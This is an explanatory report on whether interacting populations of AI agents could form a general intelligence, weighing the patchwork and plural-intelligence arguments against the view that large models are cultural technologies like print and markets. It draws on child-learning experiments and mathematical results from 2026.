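# Could Interacting AI Agents Become a General Intelligence? The Population Argument and the Cultural Technology Objection

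## What exactly is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do any task people can routinely do. Most people who write about it imagine that a company will eventually train a single model that can do all of this. Two groups of researchers reject this picture for different reasons. One group expects general intelligence to appear first in many limited AI programs working together. The other thinks today's AI models are the same kind of thing as print, library catalogues and markets, and that making them larger will not turn them into minds.

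The population argument has a narrower and a broader version. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that an AGI may at first be a patchwork of agents with different skills, which pass tasks to one another and can together do what none of them can alone. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make the broader argument, which draws on history. They think the idea of a single vast mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong", and that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of connecting minds. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. They write that the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people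 interacting with an even larger number of AI agents.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that a large model lets people use information that other people have gathered, as a book or a search engine does. It also reorganises that information, much as a market condenses many facts about supply and demand into a price. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day be an intelligent agent, but they hold that large models are a different kind of thing and that "scaling", or adding data and computing power to current designs, will not change this. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, compares the fear that such models will grow into uncontrollable AGIs to having nightmares about card catalogues going feral, in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*.

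### From human text to a population of agents

A large model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on a huge number of adjustable values called weights. Developers collect an enormous amount of human-made text (or pictures, or sound) and have the network guess, over and over, what comes next. Take the opening of a job application, "I am writing to apply for the". The network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and an algorithm then shifts the weights a little so that the word that really followed becomes more probable. For a text with the words w1, w2, w3 and so on, training looks for the weights that make

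log p(w1) + log p(w2 | w1) + log p(w3 | w1, w2) + …

as large as possible, where p(w3 | w1, w2) is the probability that the network gives to the third word after the first two. Statisticians call this fitting by maximum likelihood. Shalizi, who is a statistician, takes the description literally. A prompt sets a condition, and the reply is a sample from the kind of text that tends to follow such a prompt. The model also treats different-looking prompts as similar where the difference makes little difference to what follows, which is why it can give a sensible answer to a question that appears nowhere in its training text.

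Then comes reinforcement learning. Here the model produces attempts of its own, and an algorithm shifts the weights towards the attempts that earn a reward. Training now aims at a high average reward, and no longer at matching somebody's text. The reward can come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Farrell and colleagues discuss the ratings and count them as one more channel through which human judgment gets into the models. For ratings that seems right. It fits automatic checks less well, since the reward then goes to whatever works, including a solution that no person ever wrote down. (People still pick the problems and write the checks.)

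Reinforcement learning has also become more important since the cultural technology argument appeared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, progress since January 2025 has come increasingly from training after the text-prediction stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from sheer size. So a claim about "scaling" in Farrell and colleagues' sense covers only part of what developers now do.

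A model by itself takes in text, puts out text and stops. To make an agent, a developer puts the model in a loop. A program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser and a way to run code. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it, the program runs the tool and feeds the result back in, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The program also keeps notes, so the model can use information from step 3 at step 200. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a system driven by a large model, with added perception, reasoning, planning, tool use and memory.

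The word "agent" has an engineering sense and a philosophical one. For an engineer, anything in such a loop is an agent. Farrell and colleagues use a more demanding sense, in which an intelligent agent perceives and acts on a changing world, builds models of it, revises them as evidence comes in, and designs new goals. Shalizi denies that large models have beliefs, desires or intentions. On his account, telling a model to be an agent just makes it produce the text that would follow a description of an agent. Because the word has two senses, a paper that says "large models are not agents" does not necessarily contradict one that refers to "billions of agents." From here on, this report uses "agent" alone in the engineering sense and "intelligent agent" in the more demanding one.

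A population of agents is two or more agents that exchange messages, work or payments. Someone may have designed the arrangement, as when an agent with a large job starts copies of itself, gives each copy a part and combines the results. It may also arise without a design, as on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents meet although nobody has given them a common job.

Human members complicate the question because a firm that employs people alongside agents can already do whatever people can do. Tomašev and colleagues therefore count a mixed group as a patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense, and only where the agents set the objectives and do the coordinating while people fill in with narrow jobs. Evans and colleagues don't make this distinction because their claim is about mixed societies from the start, which makes it easier to believe but less informative about AGI.

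### AGI and transformative AI

The definition of AGI at the top, which Tomašev and colleagues use, is a test of breadth. A system that could prove a hard theorem but not run a household budget would fail it. The test doesn't require consciousness or goals. A population might therefore pass it but fail the test that Farrell and colleagues set for an intelligent agent, and some of the disagreement arises because writers have different tests in mind.

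"Transformative AI" is a measure of consequences. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first gives a rough definition: AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgment, he adds a more detailed one, which a technology can meet in any of these ways:

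- AI systems could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- AI systems could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- A technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, becomes the main driver of such a change itself.

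This is a high bar, and readers tend to underestimate it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reports that most people who come across the rough definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) covers some of the looser talk of the time, about AI reshaping businesses or enabling mass surveillance, and places all of it far short of Karnofsky's comparison.

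Karnofsky meant the term to cover more than AGI. A system that could read the scientific literature, come up with hypotheses and design experiments might speed up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did, yet be unable to do many things that any adult can. A rarer possibility is an AGI that changes little because it costs far more to run than a human salary. Karnofsky's wording also allows for more than one system, since the conditions about scientists and jobs use the plural "AI systems".

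Print and markets show why the difference matters. Farrell and colleagues say advances in print played an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and they place print, markets and bureaucracies at the centre of the social upheavals of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, as both causes and effects. Nobody thinks a printing press is a mind, so someone can consistently believe that large models will never amount to an AGI and still expect them to remake society. Farrell and colleagues also say that the comparison with print makes the potential impact of large models seem greater, but they add that nobody yet knows whether the effects will be as large.

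It is less obvious whether such a technology would meet Karnofsky's detailed definition. With print, people still do all the thinking, so an AI that resembled print would fail the conditions about unaided scientists and unaided workers. It would have to qualify as an AI-centred technology that drives the change itself. Someone can therefore coherently hold that AI will be transformative without being AGI, but they must also hold that people will direct most of the transformation.

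### Three questions that need separate answers

Debates about whether AI is "really intelligent" tend to mix up three questions. Is one of today's models an intelligent agent? Would more scale turn such a model into a general intelligence? Could a population of AI agents be generally intelligent even if none of its members is? The last two questions can each be answered yes or no, and all four combinations are consistent.

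| | A population of limited agents could be an AGI | It could not |
|---|---|---|
| **More scale would make one model an AGI** | Both routes are open, and the argument is about which comes first | The familiar picture of a single machine |
| **More scale would not** | General intelligence, if it comes from large models, comes from organising many of them | Large models remain a cultural technology, however large they get and however many run together |

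Whether a present-day model already counts as an intelligent agent is a separate question, and either answer is compatible with every position in this dispute. Someone might accept that models are intelligent agents of a limited sort but doubt that any number of them could form a general intelligence. Someone else might deny that a model is an intelligent agent at all and still expect a population of models to form a general intelligence.

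The cultural technology camp supplies the best examples for that last position. Shalizi remarks that markets, bureaucracies, democracies and scientific disciplines all do things no individual mind could. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi write that such institutions make collective problem-solving possible on a vast scale but have nothing that deserves to be called intention. If a market can do more than any trader in it, then showing that one model is not an intelligent agent does not rule out a generally intelligent population of models.

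A sceptic needs another premise to reach that conclusion, and Farrell and colleagues offer one. They argue that markets and print work only because the individuals who use them can observe the world, form new beliefs and set new goals. If large models replace those people, the institution may lose the capacities that made it clever. The two camps seem to disagree mainly about whether models can supply these capacities themselves, or whether enough of them can arise from the models' interaction.

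Some combinations of views are inconsistent. Someone who thinks an AGI must have its own goals, and that parts without goals can never form a whole that has them, cannot also expect a population of goalless models to become an AGI. It is also inconsistent to deny that any system built from large models could be an AGI while allowing that a patchwork of them might.

James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who also works at Google, co-wrote leading statements of both views. He is the fourth author of the 2025 paper on cultural technologies and the first author of the 2026 paper on a plural intelligence explosion. The papers are more compatible than their titles suggest, and their positions overlap roughly in the lower left box of the table. Both reject the idea of a lone superintelligent machine. In the 2025 paper, Evans and his co-authors already suggest building "society-like"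 groups of large models that debate each other and arrive at hybrid perspectives. In the 2026 paper, Evans cites the earlier one for the idea that what moves into computers is social intelligence in an external form.

Evans's papers are still somewhat in tension with each other. In 2025 he and his co-authors called the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". A year later, with different co-authors, he wrote of multitudes of "socially intelligent minds", most of them non-biological. The later paper does not explain the difference. Evans may have changed his mind about the models, the models may have changed, or the papers may contain sentences that not every author would have chosen.

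### Which models?

All of these claims concern "current" systems, which keep changing. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, listed tasks that most specialists agreed AI could not do, including carrying out projects of several days independently and solving mathematical problems that require novel insight. On November 20, 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the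 next day.

The case for a patchwork AGI goes out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues base their premise that single agents are limited partly on time horizons, which they wrote were under three hours on software tasks for most models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

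Claims about what a large model can do go out of date faster than claims about what kind of thing it is. Farrell and Shalizi had seen further progress by the time they wrote their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and they still called it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right, but the more new capabilities such a claim can accommodate, the more its defenders need to explain what would count against it. Faster progress could also be a problem for the other camp, because the patchwork hypothesis would be wrong about what comes first if one model could do everything that people routinely do before any population of lesser agents could.

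## Why would scaling a cultural technology not produce general intelligence?

Farrell and colleagues made their case in four pages of *Science*, most of them about history and politics. The claim about scaling takes up one sentence: large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and scaling will not change this". The reasons for it lie scattered through the rest of the paper. Put in order, they make an argument with four premises:

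1. Writing, print, markets and bureaucracies pass on and reorganise what intelligent agents have found out, made or decided. Without such agents these technologies would have nothing to work on.
2. An intelligent agent perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds models of that world, revises them as evidence comes in, and forms new goals.
3. A large model is a statistical summary of things people have made, and it lacks those capacities.
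4. More data and more computing power make the summary better, but it remains a summary.

If all four claims are true, scaling will not turn a large model into an intelligent agent. People who expect AGI would dispute the description of large models and the claim about what scale does to them, but few would dispute the account of markets or the definition of an agent.

The conclusion also doesn't rule out AGI under every definition. Farrell and colleagues mostly write of "AGI agents", so they treat agency as part of the idea. If AGI is defined instead by the range of tasks a system can do, the argument needs another premise, that some of the things people routinely do require an intelligent agent in the demanding sense. This is plausible, since people who start new jobs routinely discover that some of what they heard at the interview was wrong. But the premise needs an argument, and the paper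 doesn't give one.

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist and one of the four authors, doubts that general intelligence exists at all. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), she told the economist Tyler Cowen that she sees in children abilities that are in tension with one another, such as exploring and getting a known job done. Her doubt is about a single underlying power, so it doesn't rule out AGI defined by a test of breadth, which a system could pass by having many separate abilities.

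### What a price leaves out

The comparison with markets goes back to Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which asked how an economy can use knowledge that no one person has in full. Much of this knowledge concerns temporary circumstances. A shipper, for example, makes a living from knowing which steamers would otherwise sail half empty. A central planner cannot collect such facts, because statistics group together things that differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

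Hayek uses tin as an example. If somebody finds a new use for tin, or one source of supply disappears, its price rises. The people who use it economise, and some switch to substitutes. The substitutes then become more expensive too, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never bought any tin. Almost none of these people know what happened, and they don't need to know whether demand rose or supply fell. Tens of thousands of them move in the right direction without an order from anyone. Hayek remarks that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have worked out the same solution, but that no such mind exists.

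Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay on AI as a social technology centres on coarse-grainings, which are simplified summaries that drop most of the detail so that people can handle the rest. The price of tin, an election result and gross domestic product are all examples. Such summaries are "lossy", which means that nobody can recover the dropped detail from them. Farrell and Shalizi start from the political scientist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who held that large societies depend on institutions that simplify, because people have a small capacity for processing information and live in a world far too complex for it. On this view, a large model is a coarse-graining of an enormous body of text. Farrell and Shalizi find it astonishing that people can now work on whole bodies of culture by typing ordinary sentences.

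The lost detail can matter a great deal. Farrell and Shalizi describe the nineteenth-century Chicago grain trade, where merchants needed a few standard grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain to lift it into a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and colleagues give a larger example from before the 2008 financial crisis, when central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

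This explains why more scale might change nothing essential. A census with ten thousand categories is better than one with a hundred, but the extra categories don't give it any ability to inquire about the people it missed. The analogy with markets, however, makes large models seem more responsive than they are. When the price of tin is wrong, someone with local knowledge can profit by trading on the difference, and the trade moves the price. A model's weights stay the same until its developers train it again, which is expensive and therefore infrequent for the largest models. Farrell treats this as the central issue in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Contact with physical reality does not directly update what large language models contain, so they are poorly placed to learn by experiment.

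### Good on average

Farrell and colleagues also make a technical prediction. Large models should be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, and least accurate in situations that are rare there or entirely new. The reason lies in the quantity that training makes small. Let c be a context, meaning the words so far. Let q(c) be how often that context turns up in the training text, and let D(c) measure how far the model's probabilities for the next word are from the actual frequencies in that context. Apart from a constant that no model can reduce, because people's writing is partly unpredictable, fitting by maximum likelihood amounts to making

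q(c1) D(c1) + q(c2) D(c2) + q(c3) D(c3) + …

as small as possible. An error in a context that turns up a thousand times as often costs a thousand times as much. Since the number of weights is limited, some errors have to remain, and training tends to leave them where they are cheap. For a context that never turns up, q(c) is zero and training puts no direct pressure on the answer. The output then depends on which familiar contexts the model treats as similar.

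Suppose that 99 out of every 100 letters with a certain opening come from ordinary offices, where the next word is "enclosed" with a probability of 0.9. The remaining letter comes from a small trade with habits of its own, where the probability is 0.1. A model that cannot tell the two sorts of letter apart does best on average by giving

0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892.

That is nearly perfect for the offices but badly wrong for the small trade. Farrell and Shalizi point out that the output may not show the difference.

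Scale helps with rare cases. A larger model has room to separate the two sorts of letter, and more data will include more examples from the small trade. Scale has no such direct effect on cases that are new because the world has changed since the developers collected the text. So the prediction is sound, but it only ranks situations by how badly a model will do, without giving the size of the errors. A model could do worst on new problems and still do better on them than most people. People also face a similar trade-off. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, Gopnik says that children are better than scientists at problems with unusual outcomes, because someone with long experience has good reason to demand a lot of evidence before dropping a well-supported assumption. Weakness on unusual cases therefore cannot be what separates models from minds. The ability to notice mistakes and learn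 from them is a better candidate.

Producing "a better summary" of what people wrote about the world may also, at some point, require building a model of the world, which is one of the capacities on the list. For example, a language model would predict the results column of a chemistry report better if something in its weights worked like chemistry. A defender of the objection can answer that a model of chemistry learned from old reports is still only as good as the reports, since nothing in text prediction would correct it against actual experiments. That seems right, but it narrows the claim from large models lacking world models to large models not revising the ones they have.

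### Imitation and innovation

The phrase "cultural technology" comes from Gopnik's work on how children learn. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) distinguish imitation, which passes knowledge or skill from one person to another, from innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Imitation saves each person from having to rediscover everything, but it would be useless if nobody ever discovered anything.

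The two can also interfere with each other. Children who watch an adult perform a complicated action often copy every step, including steps that plainly do nothing. Psychologists call this overimitation. It is an efficient way to learn customs, but a child who copies this way has not worked out which steps matter, and so has no basis for changing the routine when circumstances change.

To innovate, a learner has to solve the inverse problem, which means working back from data to whatever in the world produced it. The visual system does this when it infers objects and their distances from light on the retina, and scientists do it when they infer causes from measurements. In both cases, new evidence can overturn the conclusion. Yiu and colleagues argue that nothing in a language model's training is designed to solve this problem. They note that when a model gives a word a probability of one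 half, the outcome may be random, or the model may lack a fact that anyone could look up, and the probability is the same either way. A learner seeking the truth needs to distinguish these cases, because looking up information helps only in the second.

Yiu and colleagues also put the contrast in statistical terms. Imitation is interpolation, which stays within what is already known, and innovation is extrapolation beyond it. They admit that the border is blurred. Someone who has seen a two-foot ladder reach a shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher shelf, and a Wikipedia entry contains text that none of its editors would have produced alone. Their claim is that striking innovations need more than this, either a new idea about causes or a fresh exploration of the world. (In their own experiments, children did better than the models of 2023 at finding new uses for everyday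 objects.)

Shalizi also borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to individuals and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in a form that others can use. The alphabet is the model case, since millions of people use it who could never have invented it. In Shalizi's view, large models have absorbed nearly all the formulas, templates and stereotypes of written culture, so they can offer people a vast amount of intellect. This is the serious point behind his comparison with card catalogues, since a larger catalogue put readers in touch with more of other people's work. He also complains that people slide from "this function keeps increasing" to "this function goes to infinity". That is a fair criticism of careless forecasts, but it doesn't show where any particular curve levels off.

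The *Science* paper acknowledges that the catalogue comparison is imperfect, because a catalogue only points to books, whereas a large model can recombine their contents. Gopnik has since used a better image, the folktale of stone soup, at an event supported by the John Templeton Foundation. Travellers say they can make soup from stones, and villagers add carrots, onions and a chicken until the soup is excellent. In her version, the stones are the algorithms, and the villagers are the people who wrote the texts, rated the answers and refined the prompts.

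The stone soup story is a good account of who deserves credit, but as an argument against intelligence it would also count against people, who depend on what others contribute too. Underwood, in *A more interesting upside of AI*, cites the linguist Christopher Manning's observation that human beings are not orders of magnitude more intelligent than bonobos, and that language made the difference. Underwood accepts that AI is a cultural technology but denies that culture is a lesser substitute for intelligence. If most of what people can do also comes from other people, then dependence on human culture doesn't set large models apart, and the argument has to rest on what models cannot add.

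Proponents of the cultural technology objection see no obstacle in principle to an artificial system with the missing capacities, since human brains have them, and they note that some work in robotics already aims at them. Yiu and colleagues go further, granting that reinforcement learning systems, especially those that build a model of their surroundings, act on the world and solve something like the inverse problem, although in 2023 they judged the results "still very limited". The *Science* paper also says that large models may be able to find patterns in human knowledge that are invisible to any particular human. This is in tension with describing the models as transmitting knowledge, because nobody can have passed on a pattern that nobody had seen. A defender of the objection would have to say that the pattern was already implicit in the record, and that a person must still recognise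 its importance.

### Rewards for results

The most direct challenge comes from Silver and Sutton (2025), who accept half of the argument. Like Gopnik, they argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating human data reproduces many human abilities but is not enough, because new theorems and technologies lie beyond what the data contain. They imagine training an AI on the reasoning of different periods. With data from 5,000 years ago, it might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and with data from 300 years ago, by Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, and a system that never does this becomes, in their words, an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

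Silver and Sutton's remedy is to let systems act and learn from what happens. One of their examples is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and learned from the outcomes. Human ratings limit this kind of learning, because a rater who fails to see why a strategy is good will mark it down. "Grounded" rewards avoid this limit because they come from the environment, such as the measured strength of a new material or a student's exam result. Silver and Sutton believe that current technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already strong enough to build on.

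If they are right, the third premise is doubtful. The phrase "a statistical summary of things people have made" fits a model that has only learned to predict text. After reinforcement learning against an automatic check, the weights also reflect which of the model's own attempts worked, and no person wrote that information down. In a footnote, Shalizi observes that developers can deliberately train a model away from the distribution of its source texts, that learning from human ratings already does this to some extent, and that the possibilities are "huge". His main example is a hobbyist's image generator, trained almost entirely on its own earlier pictures of a fantasy world.

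The claim about scaling still stands, since Silver and Sutton also think that more imitation will not be enough. But as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, the claim covers less of their work.

In October 2025, Cowen objected to Gopnik that her paper with Farrell ignores reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer and could by then prove some theorems. Gopnik replied that reasoning is another pattern in the text. People who solved maths problems wrote down their steps, and a model can find the general pattern in those steps and reproduce it elsewhere. When Cowen brought up law and medicine, she asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knows more. People don't consider the written legal code a lawyer, even though it contains more law than any lawyer can remember.

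Comparing a model to a library explains its exam results well, because exams mostly test knowledge that someone has already written down. The comparison doesn't explain well what happens when a model is trained on the results of its own attempts, since libraries do not get better at proving theorems by attempting them. Human proofs explain where a model's first attempts come from, but not why some methods survive a hundred million trials and others disappear.

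Gopnik's stronger reply would be that a proof checker is a small closed world with rules that people wrote, so success there may reveal little about the open, changing world in which a two-year-old experiments. She told Cowen that a giant gap separates large models from robotics, where a system has to get its data from the real world and do something new in it. Silver and Sutton concede that reinforcement learning, which mastered chess, Go and many video games years ago, did not advance from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They expect agents with access to real-world signals to do so soon.

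The strength of the reply depends on whether discovery requires contact with *physical* reality, as Farrell puts it. Mathematics is a difficult case because mathematicians run few experiments on the physical world, yet a new proof is a discovery by anyone's standard. Farrell must either leave mathematics out of the account or allow that a proof checker is also contact with something outside the text. Leaving mathematics out has become harder to defend since Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Williams reports that independent mathematicians have confirmed.

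Reinforcement learning contributes least to the last capacity on the list, forming new goals, because somebody has to choose the reward. Silver and Sutton sketch a system in which a user asks to get fitter and a neural network turns the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The system works out what to measure, but the user supplies the goal. A system that pursued goals set by someone else, as most employees do, could still pass a test of breadth, but it would fall short of what Farrell and colleagues mean by an intelligent agent.

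### Can a technology also be an agent?

Something can be useful, or pass on other people's knowledge, and still be an agent. A sheepdog is deliberately bred and farmers use it as a means to an end, but it also perceives and acts on a changing world. A teacher passes on culture and is an agent too. Calling large models a cultural technology therefore doesn't by itself settle whether they are agents, and the argument has to rest on an account of how they work. Farrell and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as intelligent agents.

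The paper explains why people would see chatbots as agents even if they weren't. People pass on information through stories about invented characters, and the paper calls chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. People also talk about markets and states as if they had intentions, and the law treats companies as persons. This is a good reason to distrust first impressions of a chatbot, but it isn't evidence about what the system can do, because a real agent would give the same impression.

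Some systems may also fall between a tool and a mind. Farrell, in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as vast information-processing systems with a "drive" to expand. Shalizi chose that word because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human for things that are not even intelligent in the way people are. But in 2025 he wrote that large models don't have goals even in the sense that a thermostat does. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and acts to close the gap, whereas a model only produces samples.

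That is defensible as a description of a model by itself, but it doesn't carry over to a model in a loop. When an agent repairs a program, for example, the software around the model runs the tests, feeds the failures back in and continues until the tests pass. The whole system has a setting, a comparison and a way of closing the gap, so it meets the thermostat standard whether or not the model alone does. A thermostat is still a long way from a two-year-old, but developers moved the system up Shalizi's scale by building software around the model, without needing to scale the model itself.

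### Who does the discovering?

Farrell and colleagues count science and markets as social technologies, yet people use them to find out things that no individual could have found out alone. This seems to weaken the contrast between passing on knowledge and discovering it. Farrell and colleagues can reply with their first premise, that such institutions work only because the individuals in them can learn from the world. The reply is convincing for Hayek's tin market, where the price moves only if somebody knows about the lost supply or the new use for tin.

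It is less clear how much each participant has to contribute. Shalizi retells an episode from January 1956, when Simon and the computer scientist Allen Newell had written Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems in logic, but had no computer to run it on. Simon gathered his wife, their three children (aged nine, eleven and thirteen) and some graduate students, and gave each of them a card with one part of the program or its memory. The group proved the theorems by following the instructions on the cards. Simon later wrote that the participants were no more responsible for the result than the slave boy in Plato's *Meno*, whom Socrates leads through a geometry problem by asking questions.

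Nobody in that room needed to revise a belief or form a new goal. The rules on the cards and the pattern in which people followed them were enough. But Newell and Simon wrote the cards, and some of the cards contained the axioms of logic. The episode therefore fits both readings, because the group found proofs that its members did not understand, but it relied on intelligence that had been built into the cards beforehand.

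Some writers see no sharp line between discovering and transmitting. According to Farrell, Leif Weatherby (*Language Machines*) draws on structuralism, the theory that words get their meaning from their place in a system of language. For Weatherby, the most important properties of language depend neither on the world it describes nor on what speakers intend. A structuralist of this kind sees no defect in a model trained only on text, but the theory gives no reason to expect general intelligence from such a model either. Underwood's version is more hopeful about novelty. Writing at first only recorded speech, and Plato complained that a text cannot answer a question, but writing later made possible the index, the novel and the scientific paper. Underwood expects models of culture to open up new ways of thinking too, with people doing the exploring.

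Gopnik said at the event in Los Angeles that changing her mind would take a system that could explore the external world by itself and revise what it thought as a result. She told Cowen she would be impressed by models that designed experiments and so revealed something new about the world, and he answered that they already did this in biology. Naming such a test in advance matters because otherwise any result can be made to fit the distinction between imitation and innovation. Yiu and colleagues propose that if a model trained only on language can do something, this suggests that imitation is enough for it. That was a sensible conclusion about grammar, which models had surprisingly learned from text alone. But if the same rule were applied to every new ability, each discovery by a model would count as evidence that the discovery had needed no innovation.

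## Do current models discover anything, or only pass on what people know?

Yiu and colleagues tested the distinction between imitation and innovation with an experiment about missing tools. In the innovation half, participants chose an object to use for drawing a circle without a compass. The options were a ruler, which people associate with compasses but which doesn't help here; a teapot, which has a round bottom to trace; and a stove, which is no use. In the imitation half, participants saw the same objects and chose the one that goes best with a compass, where the right answer is the ruler. A model that had only learned which things people mention together should do well on the imitation half, then pick the ruler again when the task is to draw the circle.

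Forty-two children aged three to seven took part, along with 30 adults and five language models. The children watched animations, while the models received a written description. In further work, children also managed with the text alone. Because a model's answer could depend on the order of the options, the researchers put every question to each model six times, once in each possible order.

| | Which object goes with the usual tool? | Which object would do the job? |
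|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would score about 33%. Text-davinci-003 scored 8.9%, which is too low for the model to have been guessing and fits the prediction that a model would keep choosing the ruler. But GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than four months later, scored 75.9% on the same questions. It scored 9.3 points below the children, which is less than twice the standard error of the difference (about 5.3 points), so that gap could be due to chance. The gap between GPT-4 and the adults, which Yiu and colleagues stress, is much less likely to be due to chance. They could not tell whether GPT-4 did better because it had trained on images or because people had rated its answers.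 These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

### The blicket detector

Gopnik's group also studies how children work out cause and effect, using a machine called a blicket detector. It lights up and plays music when somebody puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Because the word and the machine are both made up, nobody can solve the task by remembering how light switches work. Some machines need only one blicket to turn on, while others need a combination.

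Psychologists use the term "overhypothesis" for a belief about which kind of rule to expect. This belief affects which trials seem worth making. For example, a red block and a blue block together might make the machine light up, while the red block alone does nothing. Someone who assumes that single blocks work will conclude that the blue one is a blicket and stop testing. Only someone who thinks the machine might need a combination has a reason to try the blue block alone. If that fails too, the machine must need both blocks.

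In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children first watched demonstrations. One group saw evidence that pointed to the relevant kinds of rule, while the other saw evidence that fitted many kinds. All the children then freely explored a new detector with objects of new shapes and colours. They explored in many different ways, and Yiu and colleagues report that even four-year-olds worked out which objects activated the detector (the "blickets") and used them to make it go.

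The language models did not arrive at the right overhypotheses. Yiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA a written record of what children had done and seen, then asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The children's task was slightly different, because they chose their own trials, while the models had to work from someone else's. Some models also cited the group's published blicket papers as the source of their answers, so the task was not new to them.

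Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022) removed the first of these differences in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*. They adapted the detector so that a program could place and remove objects itself, for as long as it needed, before the test. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms practised on every kind of rule beforehand but were still very limited compared with the children.

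Later models have kept part of this weakness. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which agents built on language models reliably found the rule when single objects were enough, but failed when it took a combination. Adults share this bias towards single-object rules, but young children don't. The cultural technology view easily explains this, because a model that learned from adults' writing would pick up their assumptions. But adults with this bias still invent things, so the bias doesn't show that models can't. The 2026 paper's subtitle also credits "architectural scaffolding", meaning software built around the model, with enabling agents to reorganise the set of hypotheses they consider. If so, the failure is partly due to how the agents were set up, and fixing it may not require a different kind of model.

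### Proofs from the autumn of 2026

Mathematics allows a more direct test, because a model cannot have read the proof of a theorem that nobody has proved. People contributed much more to some of the results from October to December 2026 than to others.

As far as anyone has reported, people contributed least to the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to find values that meet every condition. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n, but the hypothesis said that, for some fixed number c above zero, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles.

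An internal Claude model found an algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, the number of variables. According to the provenance statement in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced the core algorithm on October 16 with 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and a version in Lean lets a computer check the steps. The statement doesn't say who gave the model the problem.

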